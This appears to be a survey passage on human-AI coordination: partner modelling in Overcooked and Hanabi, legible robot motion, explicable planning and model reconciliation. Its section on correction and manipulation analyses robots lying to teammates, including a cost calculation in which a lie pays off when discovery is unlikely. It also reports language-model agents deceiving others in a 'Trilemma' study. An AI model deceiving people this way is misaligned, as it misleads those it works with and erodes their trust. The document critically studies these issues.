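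Barrett and colleagues then placed the agent in teams that students had programmed for a class. The agent knew only four types of teammate, which the researchers had written by hand, and none matched the students' programs. The teams made 13.36 catches on average, compared with 9.97 when the student's own predator played in the agent's place. So a set of types can be useful even if none is exactly right, as long as some come close. The agent did better still when it first watched its new teammates for 100 steps and combined these observations with data from 28 other student teams.

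Simulating future play was impractical in a soccer game with continuous movement, so Barrett and colleagues used PLASTIC-Policy. It learns a separate policy for playing with each past team, then follows the policy for the team it seems most likely to be playing with. The agent trained with seven teams from a 2013 robot soccer competition and then joined one of them without knowing which. After five short games, it ranked the correct team first 90% of the time.

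The agent learned this quickly because it watched its teammates' movements. A rival method tried the seven policies and tracked how often the team scored with each. In the larger version of the game, with four attackers and five defenders, the rival needed 12,000 games to overtake a single policy trained on data from all seven teams. PLASTIC–Policy was significantly better than both from the third game. However, the correct team was always among the seven, so the soccer test measured only whether the agent could recognize a team it knew, not how it would cope with one it had never met.

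### Separating rules from conventions

PLASTIC–Policy learns a whole policy for each team, including much about soccer that is the same with every team. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, divide the agent's network so that it can keep this shared knowledge when its partner changes. A task module learns what the rules of the game require, and a separate partner module for each partner i learns that partner's conventions. The agent combines them by multiplication:

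πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) × hᵢ(a | z),

where g is the task module's probability for action a in situation s, hᵢ is the partner module's, and z is a summary of the situation that the task module passes on.

In one game, two players each pull one of several levers and score a point if they pull the same good one. Suppose levers 2 and 4 are good, and half of the agent's past partners settled on each. The task module should learn to give these two levers a probability of 0.5 each and the others zero. With a new partner, the agent then only has to find out which of the two to pull, without trying the bad levers. If only one lever is good, the task module already determines the answer and there is no convention to learn.

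Nothing in the multiplication itself forces the modules to divide the knowledge in this way, because the task module could absorb one partner's habits and the partner modules could correct for them. Shih and colleagues therefore penalise the difference between the task module's output and the agent's average policy across all its partners:

Σₐ | g(a | s) − (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s) |.

When the agent meets a new partner, it keeps the trained task module as a starting point and adds a new partner module. When the task changes, it freezes the partner modules and retrains the task module with some of its old partners. It can then play the new task with the rest of them without practising it with them. This works only if partners keep their conventions in situations where the value of their options has not changed.

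To check whether people do this, Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs of people play the lever game from separate rooms. Each pair had five tries at three situations and then moved on to a new task. In one new situation, the two good levers were the same as before, and in another they were different. On their first try, pairs matched much more often when the good levers were the same.

The divided network with the penalty generally adapted to computer partners faster than the alternatives did in the lever game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi. In one test, Shih and colleagues built the partners from the recorded choices of the people in their study, but no one played with the agent live.

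Their model also assumes that a partner's choices in different situations are independent. Type-based reasoning links them, so one clockwise move changes what the agent expects everywhere in the kitchen. This lets the agent learn faster when a partner's habits are correlated, but leads to wrong predictions when they aren't.

### Settling for an average response

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) show in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* how an agent with a memory can fail to learn to recognise each partner and respond accordingly. In principle, it could learn this without types or separate modules if it trained with enough partners.

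In the signalling game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Different Alices use different codes. Bob earns 1 point for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets nothing if he passes. He then learns the correct number, and the game continues for 16 rounds.

If all codes are equally likely, a Bob who ignores earlier rounds is right one time in four. He then loses an average of 0.5 points per guess, so he does better to pass every time. A Bob who remembers what each signal meant can earn about 13 points over the 16 rounds. But training improves a policy in small steps, and a Bob who has only partly learned to use his memory can do worse than one who always passes. For example, if he is right 40% of the time, he still loses an average of 0.2 points per guess. Training may therefore stop at a policy that treats every partner alike.

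In Ni and colleagues' tests, a single agent trained with a few partners adapted about as well as an agent built to select among several policies. The single agent fell behind as the number of training partners grew. Training with a wide range of partners usually makes agents more robust, but it can also make adaptation harder to learn.

Their alternative sorts the training partners into groups and trains one policy for each. It measures how similar two trained pairs of cooks are by dividing their average score after swapping partners by their average score with their own partners. For each group, it also trains a network to predict the next step a cook intends, such as picking up an onion, and it trains a general network to make the same predictions for all the groups together. During a game, the agent uses the policy for the group whose network's predictions have stayed closest to the general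 network's. Ni and colleagues call this theory of mind, a psychology term for reasoning about what others believe and intend.

With ten training partners, this agent matched or beat a single policy in six of seven Overcooked kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, both agents improved as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75, but the agent with several policies gained more. All the partners in these tests were programs.

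An agent with several behaviours available can also end up using only one. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes this problem in hierarchical agents, where a manager network picks a skill and a second network carries it out. Rewarding the agent only for finished soups does little to keep its skills distinct, so they can merge into one dominant behaviour.

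Ahmad and colleagues add a bonus, D(π(a | s, z)‖π(a | s)), where z now stands for the chosen skill and D is the KL divergence. The bonus is large when the agent's actions under one skill differ from its average behaviour across skills. It depends only on the agent's own actions, so it does not ensure that the skills suit different partners. The manager has to learn from the score which skill suits which partner.

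Twenty-four people played Overcooked with this agent and with HiPT, an earlier hierarchical agent.

| Kitchen | Average reward with HiPT | Average reward with Ahmad and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 |

Ahmad and colleagues report an improvement of 22% to 47%, but the averages they list imply 30% to 75%. The new agent also learns when to end a skill, whereas HiPT ends skills at random, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus.

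### Partners who change their habits

People may change their habits during a game, partly in response to the agent. An agent with strong evidence for one type will then be slow to adapt. In the ring-shaped kitchen, ten clockwise moves put the odds at more than a million to one in favor of the clockwise type, and the agent would need to see ten anticlockwise moves before it considered both types equally likely again.

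Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, deal with this through an algorithm called fixed share. After each update, it takes a small fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among the K types:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/K.

Every type therefore keeps a weight of at least α/K. With α = 0.05 in the ring-shaped kitchen, three anticlockwise moves after a long clockwise run are enough to make the agent favour the anticlockwise type.

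Their agent, TALENTS, also learns its types from data. A network summarises recent play in a few numbers and uses them to predict a cook's next actions. The program then sorts these summaries into clusters, which serve as the types, and trains one agent that adjusts its actions to the type it is given. In a test where the partner switched strategy halfway through a game, a version without fixed share kept its original belief and scored noticeably lower in the second half.

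Li and colleagues made Overcooked harder by adding a second recipe and time limits on orders. With unfamiliar programs as partners, TALENTS averaged 431 points over four kitchens. GAMMA, which trains with partners drawn from a generative model, averaged 323, and a single policy trained with a population of partners averaged 195. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the order was reversed, and TALENTS scored 28, GAMMA 41 and the single policy 70. Li and colleagues suspect that preparing for many kinds of partner, including uncooperative ones, is a disadvantage in a kitchen with rigid roles.

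They then recruited 119 people, each of whom played a four-minute round with each of the three agents in one of three kitchens. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two agents (p < .05), and people rated it easier to work with and more trustworthy than the single policy.

Li and colleagues argue that fixed share also limits the damage from a completely new strategy, because the agent does no worse than if it had responded to the most similar strategy it knows. But fixed share's mathematical guarantee covers only how well the agent predicts its partner's actions, and one wrong prediction can lose a team most of its points, as with the planners that got stuck in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens.

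### Adapting from a record of past games

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses no list of types. It gives a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, a record of the last five games with the current partner. The researchers trained the transformer on games between 36 simulated cooks with different hidden preferences and agents that had each learned a best response to one of these cooks. From the record and the current situation, it predicts what the best-response agent would do. Its weights don't change after training, so all adaptation comes from the record, which starts empty.

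Wang and colleagues measured each agent's score as a share of the score that a best response to the same partner would get. Across five kitchens, CooT reached 0.57, compared with 0.44 for Yu and colleagues' method of training one agent with the same kind of partners. A network that imitated the best-response agents without any record reached 0.40, and one that had a record of only the current game reached 0.42, which suggests that much of CooT's advantage comes from its record of earlier games.

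Two other methods also used earlier games but compressed them into a short summary. They scored 0.29 and 0.24, lower than the methods that ignored earlier games. Wang and colleagues suggest that the summaries lost details that matter for coordination and misled the agent about unfamiliar partners. However, CooT's performance fell when its record was longer than five games, probably because the older games no longer reflected how the pair played.

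CooT is better suited to a regular partner than to a stranger it plays with once. With a new simulated partner, it kept improving for about the first 15 games. When the partner changed abruptly, CooT needed one to six games to recover. TALENTS, in contrast, can update its belief after every action.

In a study by Wang and colleagues, 36 people each played eight rounds of Coordination Ring with each of four agents. CooT averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53.0 for an MEP agent, 51.0 for the network without a record of past games, and 40.5 for Yu and colleagues' method. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner, although they rated it only slightly more adaptive than the MEP agent (3.1 compared with 2.9). With simulated partners in the same kitchen, CooT had scored no better than Yu and colleagues' method, so those tests did not predict how much the record would help with people.

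### A convention or a limitation?

All these methods infer what a partner tends to do, but the same behaviour can have different causes. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who always leaves bulky objects for a household robot to carry. The person may prefer to divide the chores this way, or may be unable to lift the objects. If it is a preference, the pair could agree on another arrangement, depending on how willing the person is to change. If the person is unable to lift the objects, any plan in which they carry one will fail.

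Tisnikar and colleagues describe a partner with a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether the person can lift heavy objects. After each task, the agent samples possible lists, predicts how the pair would have acted under each one, and gives more weight to lists whose predictions resemble what happened. An inability to lift heavy objects affects every chore that involves them, so the agent can use its estimate in tasks it has never done with that person, whereas a policy learned for one kitchen or game does not transfer like this.

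The original version compared the partner's behaviour with a single good plan for each list. This worked with simulated partners that planned well, but it was unreliable when Tisnikar and colleagues applied it to 225 recorded Overcooked games from 15 people. People often chose a different workable plan or a poor one, and the program could mistake this for an inability. The estimates improved substantially when the program compared each game with a varied set of plausible plans.

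## Planning around what people expect

While an agent learns its partner's habits, the partner also forms expectations about the agent, which can be wrong. A robot that takes the best route it knows may confuse a colleague who has an older map or thinks the robot can't fit through a gap. A planner can account for these expectations before the robot moves.

Research on human-aware planning for robots began with people's needs and presence. Alami, Clodic and colleagues (2006), in *Toward Human-Aware Robot Task Planning*, presented planners that consider people's abilities and preferences, and the constraints of having people nearby. Montreuil, Clodic and Alami, in *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, describe a planner of this kind, HATP, which aims for "socially acceptable" plans. Later researchers added what people believe about the robot. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017),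 in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, set out the problem with three models:

- M_R is the robot's model of the task. It contains the current state, the goal, and the cost, requirements and effects of each action.
- M_H is the person's own model, which guides what the person does.
- M_B is what the person believes about the robot's task and abilities.

The robot has to estimate M_H and M_B. It uses M_H to predict the person's actions, as the Overcooked planners did with a model trained to imitate human players, and M_B to predict which of its own actions will surprise the person.

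Many of these planners assume that people expect whatever plan is optimal according to M_B. This works for routes and tools but misses pure conventions. In the driving game, left and right are equally good, so a planner with a model of the road but not of local traffic would treat both as equally expected. The convention has to be part of M_B, or the robot has to learn it from people's reactions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes planners that use people's feedback in this way.

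### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

Suppose two objects stand close together on a table, and a robot reaches for the one on the right. The predictable movement goes straight to it, but at first an observer can't tell which object the hand is heading for. If the hand first swings out to the right, the observer can soon rule out the left object, but few observers would expect the detour.

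Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a score for each property. They assume that the observer expects efficient movement, so a path that costs C has a predictability score of exp(−C). They also assume that the observer compares goals with Bayes' rule. If the goals are equally likely at the start, and only the cheapest way of finishing the movement counts, this gives

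P(goal | movement so far) ∝ exp[V(start) − V(now)],

where V is the cost of the cheapest path to that goal, first from the starting point and then from the hand's current position.

Suppose the cost is the length of the path, and two objects are 4 units ahead of the hand, one 1 unit to the left and the other 1 unit to the right. Halfway along the straight path to the right object, the hand is 2.06 units from that object and 2.5 from the left one, so the observer gives the right object a probability of 0.61. If the hand is the same distance forward but 1.5 units to the right of its starting point, it is still 2.06 units from the right object but 3.2 from the left one, and the probability rises to 0.76. This detour adds 0.44 units to the path, which lowers the predictability score by about 35%. With three objects in a row, however, the straight path to the middle one is also the most legible,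 because a swing to either side would suggest a different goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos in which a point, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human moved to a goal, either directly or with a detour. One group drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. They rated the direct movement 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Another group stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the movement with a detour got 6.75 and the direct one 5.73 (p = .019).

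Both effects were small, and the first did not hold for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to grasp the object from above. People may expect a robot to move efficiently but disagree about what is efficient for that robot.

In a second experiment, larger detours made the robot's goal clearer only up to a point. In a follow-up, 90 people saw just the first half of a movement. They were more confident about the goal after a moderate detour than after an extreme one, and the extreme detour made them more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested such motion in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and reported better performance and more trust or comfort.

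### Meeting expectations or explaining

Explicable planning applies the idea of predictability to whole plans. The robot looks for a plan π that works in its own model and minimises

C(π, M_R) + λ d(π, M_B),

where C is the plan's cost, d is its distance from the nearest plan the person expects, and λ sets the penalty for surprise.

The robot can also keep its surprising plan and correct the person's beliefs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues call this model reconciliation (*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, 2017). The robot typically looks for the smallest set of corrections, E, that makes its plan optimal in the person's corrected model, M_B + E.

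Suppose a colleague expects a delivery robot to take a route with a penalty of 12, but the robot knows one with a penalty of 10. Surprising the colleague has a penalty of 3, and giving an explanation has a penalty of 1.

| Choice | Route | Surprise | Explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the expected route | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Take the cheaper route without explaining | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
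| Take the cheaper route and explain | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

The robot should explain. The unexpected route saves only 2, so if explaining added more than that, perhaps because the colleague was busy, the robot should take the expected route. But if the colleague remembers the explanation, the robot has to give it only once. Ten trips then total 101, compared with 120 by the expected route.

MEGA, the planner in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, makes a similar choice by minimising the number of corrections plus α times the plan's extra cost to the robot. In the delivery example, one correction avoids an extra cost of 2, so the robot explains if α is above 0.5. MEGA solves a new planning problem for every version of the person's model it considers, which can be slow. In one bartending problem, it took 19 seconds when the two models differed in two ways and 93 minutes when they differed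 in ten.

Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 paper uses the Fetch robot to illustrate explanation. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this sees no reason for the robot to tuck in its arm. The smallest sufficient explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm.

This explanation fails if the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers the torso, because the robot's plan will then seem to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can overturn it in this way. Monotonic explanations are usually longer.

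### Do the explanations work?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports two studies based on a search-and-rescue robot in a damaged building. In the first, 22 people took the robot's role and explained routes to a teammate by marking changes on the teammate's outdated map. When they could mark anything, most marked every difference. When the researchers asked for as little information as necessary, most gave the smallest sufficient explanation. Many also added written comments, which suggests that corrections to the map did not cover everything they wanted to explain.

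In the second study, 27 people saw a robot's route on an outdated map and judged whether it was the best available. They could request an explanation for a small loss of points, and those who did nearly always judged the route correctly. The study also included routes that looked best on the outdated map, and "balanced" ones that came between these and the robot's best routes.

| Route | Average cost to the robot | Average corrections needed |
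|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the person's map | 16 | 0 |

The averages come from partly different maps, so they give only a rough idea of what the robot gives up to meet expectations. People requested explanations about as often for balanced routes as for the robot's best ones, since both looked wrong on their map. They also requested explanations about a third of the time when the route was the best on their own map. The scoring rewarded caution, but people may also find it hard to tell which route is best. A planner that assumes they can always tell will underestimate how often it needs to explain its routes.

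### Explaining without a model of the person

These methods also assume that the robot knows what the person believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by using a language model. The robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, and the user first asks a question, such as why it can't grasp the greenish cup. The language model compares the question with the robot's lists of known objects, objects in view and possible actions. It may then explain that a green mug is among the known objects but isn't in view.

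If the user points out that the robot has missed the mug, the system suggests moving the wheelchair for a better view or adds the mug to the robot's model. The user can also correct the model if it wrongly shows the microwave as closed.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded or photographed situations, three times each. It correctly explained missing objects every time and unmet requirements 79% of the time, and 78% of its recovery suggestions were correct. Many of the errors came from obscure names, such as a cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. When the researchers supplied a dictionary of such terms, accuracy on unmet requirements rose to 92%. A model that received only the camera image and the question did considerably worse. The researchers have not yet run a user study.

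Language models may also be able to estimate M_B directly. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found that GPT-5 agents formed accurate beliefs at every level of reasoning about what others think.

### Correction and manipulation

A robot might tell a colleague that a corridor is blocked so that she stops waiting there. It tells her this to change her behaviour, so it is steering her. But few people would object, because the information is true and lets her make a better choice.

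Chakraborti and colleagues' method allows only corrections that agree with M_R. This keeps the robot honest, although it can still be mistaken. Without that rule, the planner would choose a false explanation whenever it was shorter. In the delivery example, a lie with a penalty of 0.5 would lower the total from 11 to 10.5.

The total leaves out the loss of trust if the colleague finds out about the lie. Suppose she then ignores the robot's explanations on ten later trips that each need a new one. The robot has to take the expected route each time, which adds 1 to each trip's total. The lie saves 0.5 but adds 10 if she discovers it, so it lowers the expected total only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. This is a weak safeguard because a robot that rarely gets caught would still lie.

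Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about three ways of misleading a teammate in a search-and-rescue operation:

- reporting that an unsearched area is clear, so that the teammate searches elsewhere;
- explaining a detour by saying that one door is blocked, when the true explanation involves several piles of rubble;
- blocking the teammate's path so that they have to unlock a door that the other team member wants to use.

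The third uses no words at all, so a rule against false statements would not prevent it.

The survey had three versions, in which a person misled another person, a robot misled a person, or a person misled a robot. Opinion was divided, with most people clearly for or against the false explanation. Approval was highest, at about 60%, when the robot was misled. In the other two versions, approval fell if the teammate was going to find out. No one answered as the person being misled, so the survey doesn't show that people would accept such treatment themselves.

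Lies can also be meant to help the listener. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat healthily. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such cases with doctors who withhold bad news or prescribe placebos. Patients understand the doctor's role and expect to regain their independence, but people who work with a machine usually have no such understanding. Placebos also depend on trust, which erodes once people know that doctors deceive them.

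Even true statements can mislead. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that a minimal explanation may be a lie by omission, because it can rely on false beliefs the person still holds. *Trilemma* (2026) tested language-model agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task conflicted, and found that most of them deceived others. Forty-one made false claims, usually by drawing a false conclusion from something true. Another 66 misdirected others without making a specific false claim.

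Monotonicity is a stricter test of an explanation than truth. An explanation passes if the plan would still look best after the person learned everything else in the robot's model, so it doesn't depend on keeping them ignorant. But the test covers only the plan's cost, and the person may care about something that the robot's costs leave out, so they also need to be able to challenge the plan. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), they do this by asking about alternatives, which become new constraints for the planner. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* warns against training a system on how satisfied people are with its explanations, because people can be satisfied with misleading explanations that match what they want to hear.

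### Advice that people may not follow

Honest advice can also leave people worse off. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) studies an assistant that can only make suggestions. The user accepts each one with probability α and otherwise follows their own habits.

In one example, the user first chooses left or right. Going left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user goes left immediately and gets 0.5, and would choose at random if they reached the second choice.

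Suppose the assistant always suggests going right. The user reaches the second choice with probability α. There they go right with probability α + (1 − α)/2, so that choice is worth α on average. The expected reward for the whole task is

(1 − α)/2 + α².

This is more than 0.5 only if α is above 0.5. With α = 0.25 it is 0.44, so the user would do better without the advice, which moves them from a safe option to a risky one and then fails to get them through it.

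The remedy is to plan for what the user will actually do. If α is below 0.5, the assistant should suggest going left, which guarantees 0.5. Dieckow and Murena prove that if the assistant knows the user's habits and how likely the user is to accept advice, the best suggestions for that user never leave them worse off than they would be without help.

An assistant that doesn't know these things can estimate them with Bayes' rule. Suppose α = 0.9 and α = 0.2 start out equally likely, and the user goes left at the second choice against the assistant's advice. The probability of this is 0.05 if α is 0.9 and 0.4 if α is 0.2, so the probability that α is 0.2 rises from 50% to 89%. Dieckow and Murena's assistant updates its estimates of α and the user's own habits after every action. It then draws several possible users from its current beliefs, works out the best advice for each, and bases its suggestion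 on the average.

The experiments used simulated users in a grid world who head for a target but are drawn to some landmarks and avoid others. When users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, the assistant did significantly better than one that always suggested the best action for the task, and about as well as one that knew the user. Errors in estimating α did the most harm when the assistant greatly overestimated it.

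The assistant mostly adapts, since it takes the user's habits as given. An explanation could instead change how often the user accepts advice. If an explanation raised α from 0.4 to 0.8, the best expected reward in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.74. Dieckow and Murena don't test explanations, and they have not yet tested the method with people. In one experiment, simulated users became less willing to accept suggestions over time, and the assistant learned to save them for the most important moments.

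## How coordination with people is measured

Dieckow and Murena tested their assistant on simulated users, and much of the other evidence on coordination also comes from tests with programs rather than people. Researchers mainly measure coordination in four ways: they pair an agent with agents from other training runs, with human proxies, or with people, and they ask people what the agent was like as a partner. An agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Some of the clearest examples come from Hanabi, because researchers have used all four tests in that game.

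### Cross-play between training runs

In 2019, Bard and colleagues paired Hanabi agents from separate training runs, and the teams scored only slightly above zero. Later agents did far better. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues survey published results and warn that test conditions varied. The averages below come from their survey and are out of 25. SAD, the simplified action decoder, is a self-play method.

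| Agent | With its own copy | With other training runs | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with a side task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The side task was to predict whether a card could be played or discarded. It made separate runs compatible with one another, but the conventions they shared were apparently not ones that people use. Hu and colleagues had picked this agent for their test with the board game club because of its cross-play score. The size of the drop is uncertain because each person played one game with each agent and, as Siu and colleagues point out, the test used only two arrangements of the deck.

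Cross-play between runs of the same code could also be too easy a test, because separate teams would write their own versions of a method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues trained several implementations of Other-Play that differed in details of the code. Agents from different implementations worked together about as well as agents from the same one. This supports cross-play as a test of compatibility between programs, which is what Other-Play's designers wanted to measure. However, the experiment covered only one game, Yokai, and one training method, and all the partners were programs, so it did not test whether cross-play predicts how well agents work with people.

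### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Human proxies are meant to let researchers easily repeat tests that involve human conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues built four for their challenge, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. They used 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, an online platform whose players follow a set of written strategies called the H-Group conventions. Each proxy, which had a memory of the game so far, first learned to imitate the players in these games. It then trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitation it had learned.

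The clones were too fragile to use as they were. They scored zero in 11–18% of two-player games and 66–76% of three-player games when paired with copies of themselves. The finished proxies scored zero in at most 0.34% of games, and averaged about 23 points with two players and 21 with three.

Self-play could have replaced the human conventions with private ones, so Dizdarević and colleagues ran three checks. In the first, they paired the proxies with the clones. These teams either coordinated very well or failed completely, and the median score was at least 17 even when two of the three players were clones.

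In games held back from training, the proxies' most probable action matched the person's move 63% of the time with two players and 43–44% of the time with three. The two-player proxies' match rates were 3 and 8 percentage points lower than the clones', so the extra training made them slightly worse at predicting people. Several moves are often reasonable, though, and in two-player games the person's move was among the proxy's top four 95% of the time.

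The last check compared the proxies with people on two averages. Two-player proxies gave a hint on 45–48% of the turns when they could, and people did so on 47%. These proxies also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.

These results make it unlikely that the proxies lost human conventions wholesale, but they are weaker evidence about any particular convention. The clones learned from the same games as the proxies, and two programs could give hints exactly as often as people do but use them to convey different information. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate test is to have people play with the proxies, which they leave to future work.

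The organizers released 3,079 of the games, 1,858 for two players and 1,221 for three, and kept the proxies and the other games private so that nobody could tune an agent to them. Entrants register an evaluation in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games through a server. A second, optional task is to predict people's moves in unseen games. The released games have unusually high scores, with averages above 23 points and no score below 13. Bard and colleagues noticed that people often abandon online games once a perfect score is out of reach, so game records can give a biased picture of how people play.

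The first leaderboard, from 2025, is below. Methods that used human data had access to only the released games, except in the row marked "all games".

| Method | Two players: mean | Median | Three players: mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
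| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Self-play with a penalty for departing from a clone | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions described | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
| Cloning alone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *Best response to a clone of all games* | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 | 19 |

Off-belief learning ranked first in the two-player table without using any human data. Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained three-player version to test. The last row suggests that the best-response method mainly lacked data, since it beat off-belief learning when its clone had learned from every game. However, that comparison favors the best-response method because the same games were used to make the proxies. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, played only 100 games per test.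 Researchers tested much newer models in 2026.

Predicting people turned out to be a different skill from playing well with them. Cloning alone made the best predictions of any two-player entry but got the lowest score. The best response to a clone, which learns to complement people rather than copy them, made some of the worst predictions but got the second-highest score.

The gap between Other-Play's mean and its median comes from games that ended in zero. Giving zero to teams that lose all their lives can change which team looks better. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compared teams of people and programs with teams made up only of rule-based programs. Under that rule, the teams with people averaged 7.2 points and the program-only teams averaged 10.7. When the cards played before a loss still counted, the averages were 12.1 and 11.7.

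### The convention gap

A score shows how well a team did but not whether its members read hints in the same way. Fukushima and colleagues therefore look at each card that someone plays. They calculate the probability that the card would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is

average predicted probability of failure − actual rate of failure.

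In one of their examples, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and has a rank between 2 and 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. After subtracting the cards the player can see, eight possibilities remain, including one red 2 and two blue 4s. The other five would not fit, so the play should fail 62.5% of the time. If such plays actually failed 10% of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

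When a partner chooses hints by picking one of the player's cards at random and naming its colour or rank, every deck order that fits the game record is equally likely to have produced it. The literal prediction is then correct on average, so the gap approaches zero over many games. Fukushima and colleagues prove this for a fair shuffle and a player who knows only the game record. In about two million simulated plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

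A nonzero gap is evidence that the partner's choices carried extra information, but the gap need not come from an agreed convention. A partner who simply tends to point out playable cards also creates a gap, which reached 15.5 points in one simulation with a player who followed a fixed rule.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
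| People with programs (people's plays only) | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.4 |
| Rule-based programs together | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

The low figure for level 1 is expected, since that agent was trained to take past hints literally. The rule-based programs have almost no gap because about 82% of their plays were certain to succeed, and a certain play adds nothing to the gap, whatever the partner meant.

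The figure for people playing with programs combines results that differed greatly by partner. Two of the three programs chose hints by reasoning about what they wanted the person to do, while the third, Outer, gave informative hints without such reasoning. People took similar literal risks with all three, but their plays failed 14% and 18% of the time with the first two and 34% with Outer. The gaps between literal risk and failure rate were 24.1, 20.2 and 6.2 points. Two participants supplied more than half of the plays, but the pattern remained without their data. It also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same person's games with different partners.

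In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (October 2026), Fukushima and Puphal looked for the source of the remaining difference between people and level 5. People and level 5 play much alike in the situations that both often encounter. For example, both treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable. Level 5 makes 40% of its plays immediately after such a hint. Based on the hint's literal meaning alone, 41% of these plays would be expected to fail, but fewer than 1% do.

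People's advantage comes mainly from hints that indicate a card other than the one touched. In the finesse, for example, a player hints at one card to tell the partner to play another, from an agreed position in the hand. When people played a card that had never received a hint, right after a colour hint to a different card, only 5.7% of the plays failed, although the literal risk of failure was 69.6%. Level 5 almost never makes such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express such a hint, because each level interprets hints as the level below would have given them. The same pattern appeared in the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released.

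Level 5 nevertheless averaged 24.16 points with its own copy, well above the average of 18.52 in the human games, so a high score doesn't show that an agent shares people's conventions. When level 5 played with level 1, it still treated colour hints as instructions to play. These plays failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when level 5 played with its own copy. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than level 1's score with its own copy.

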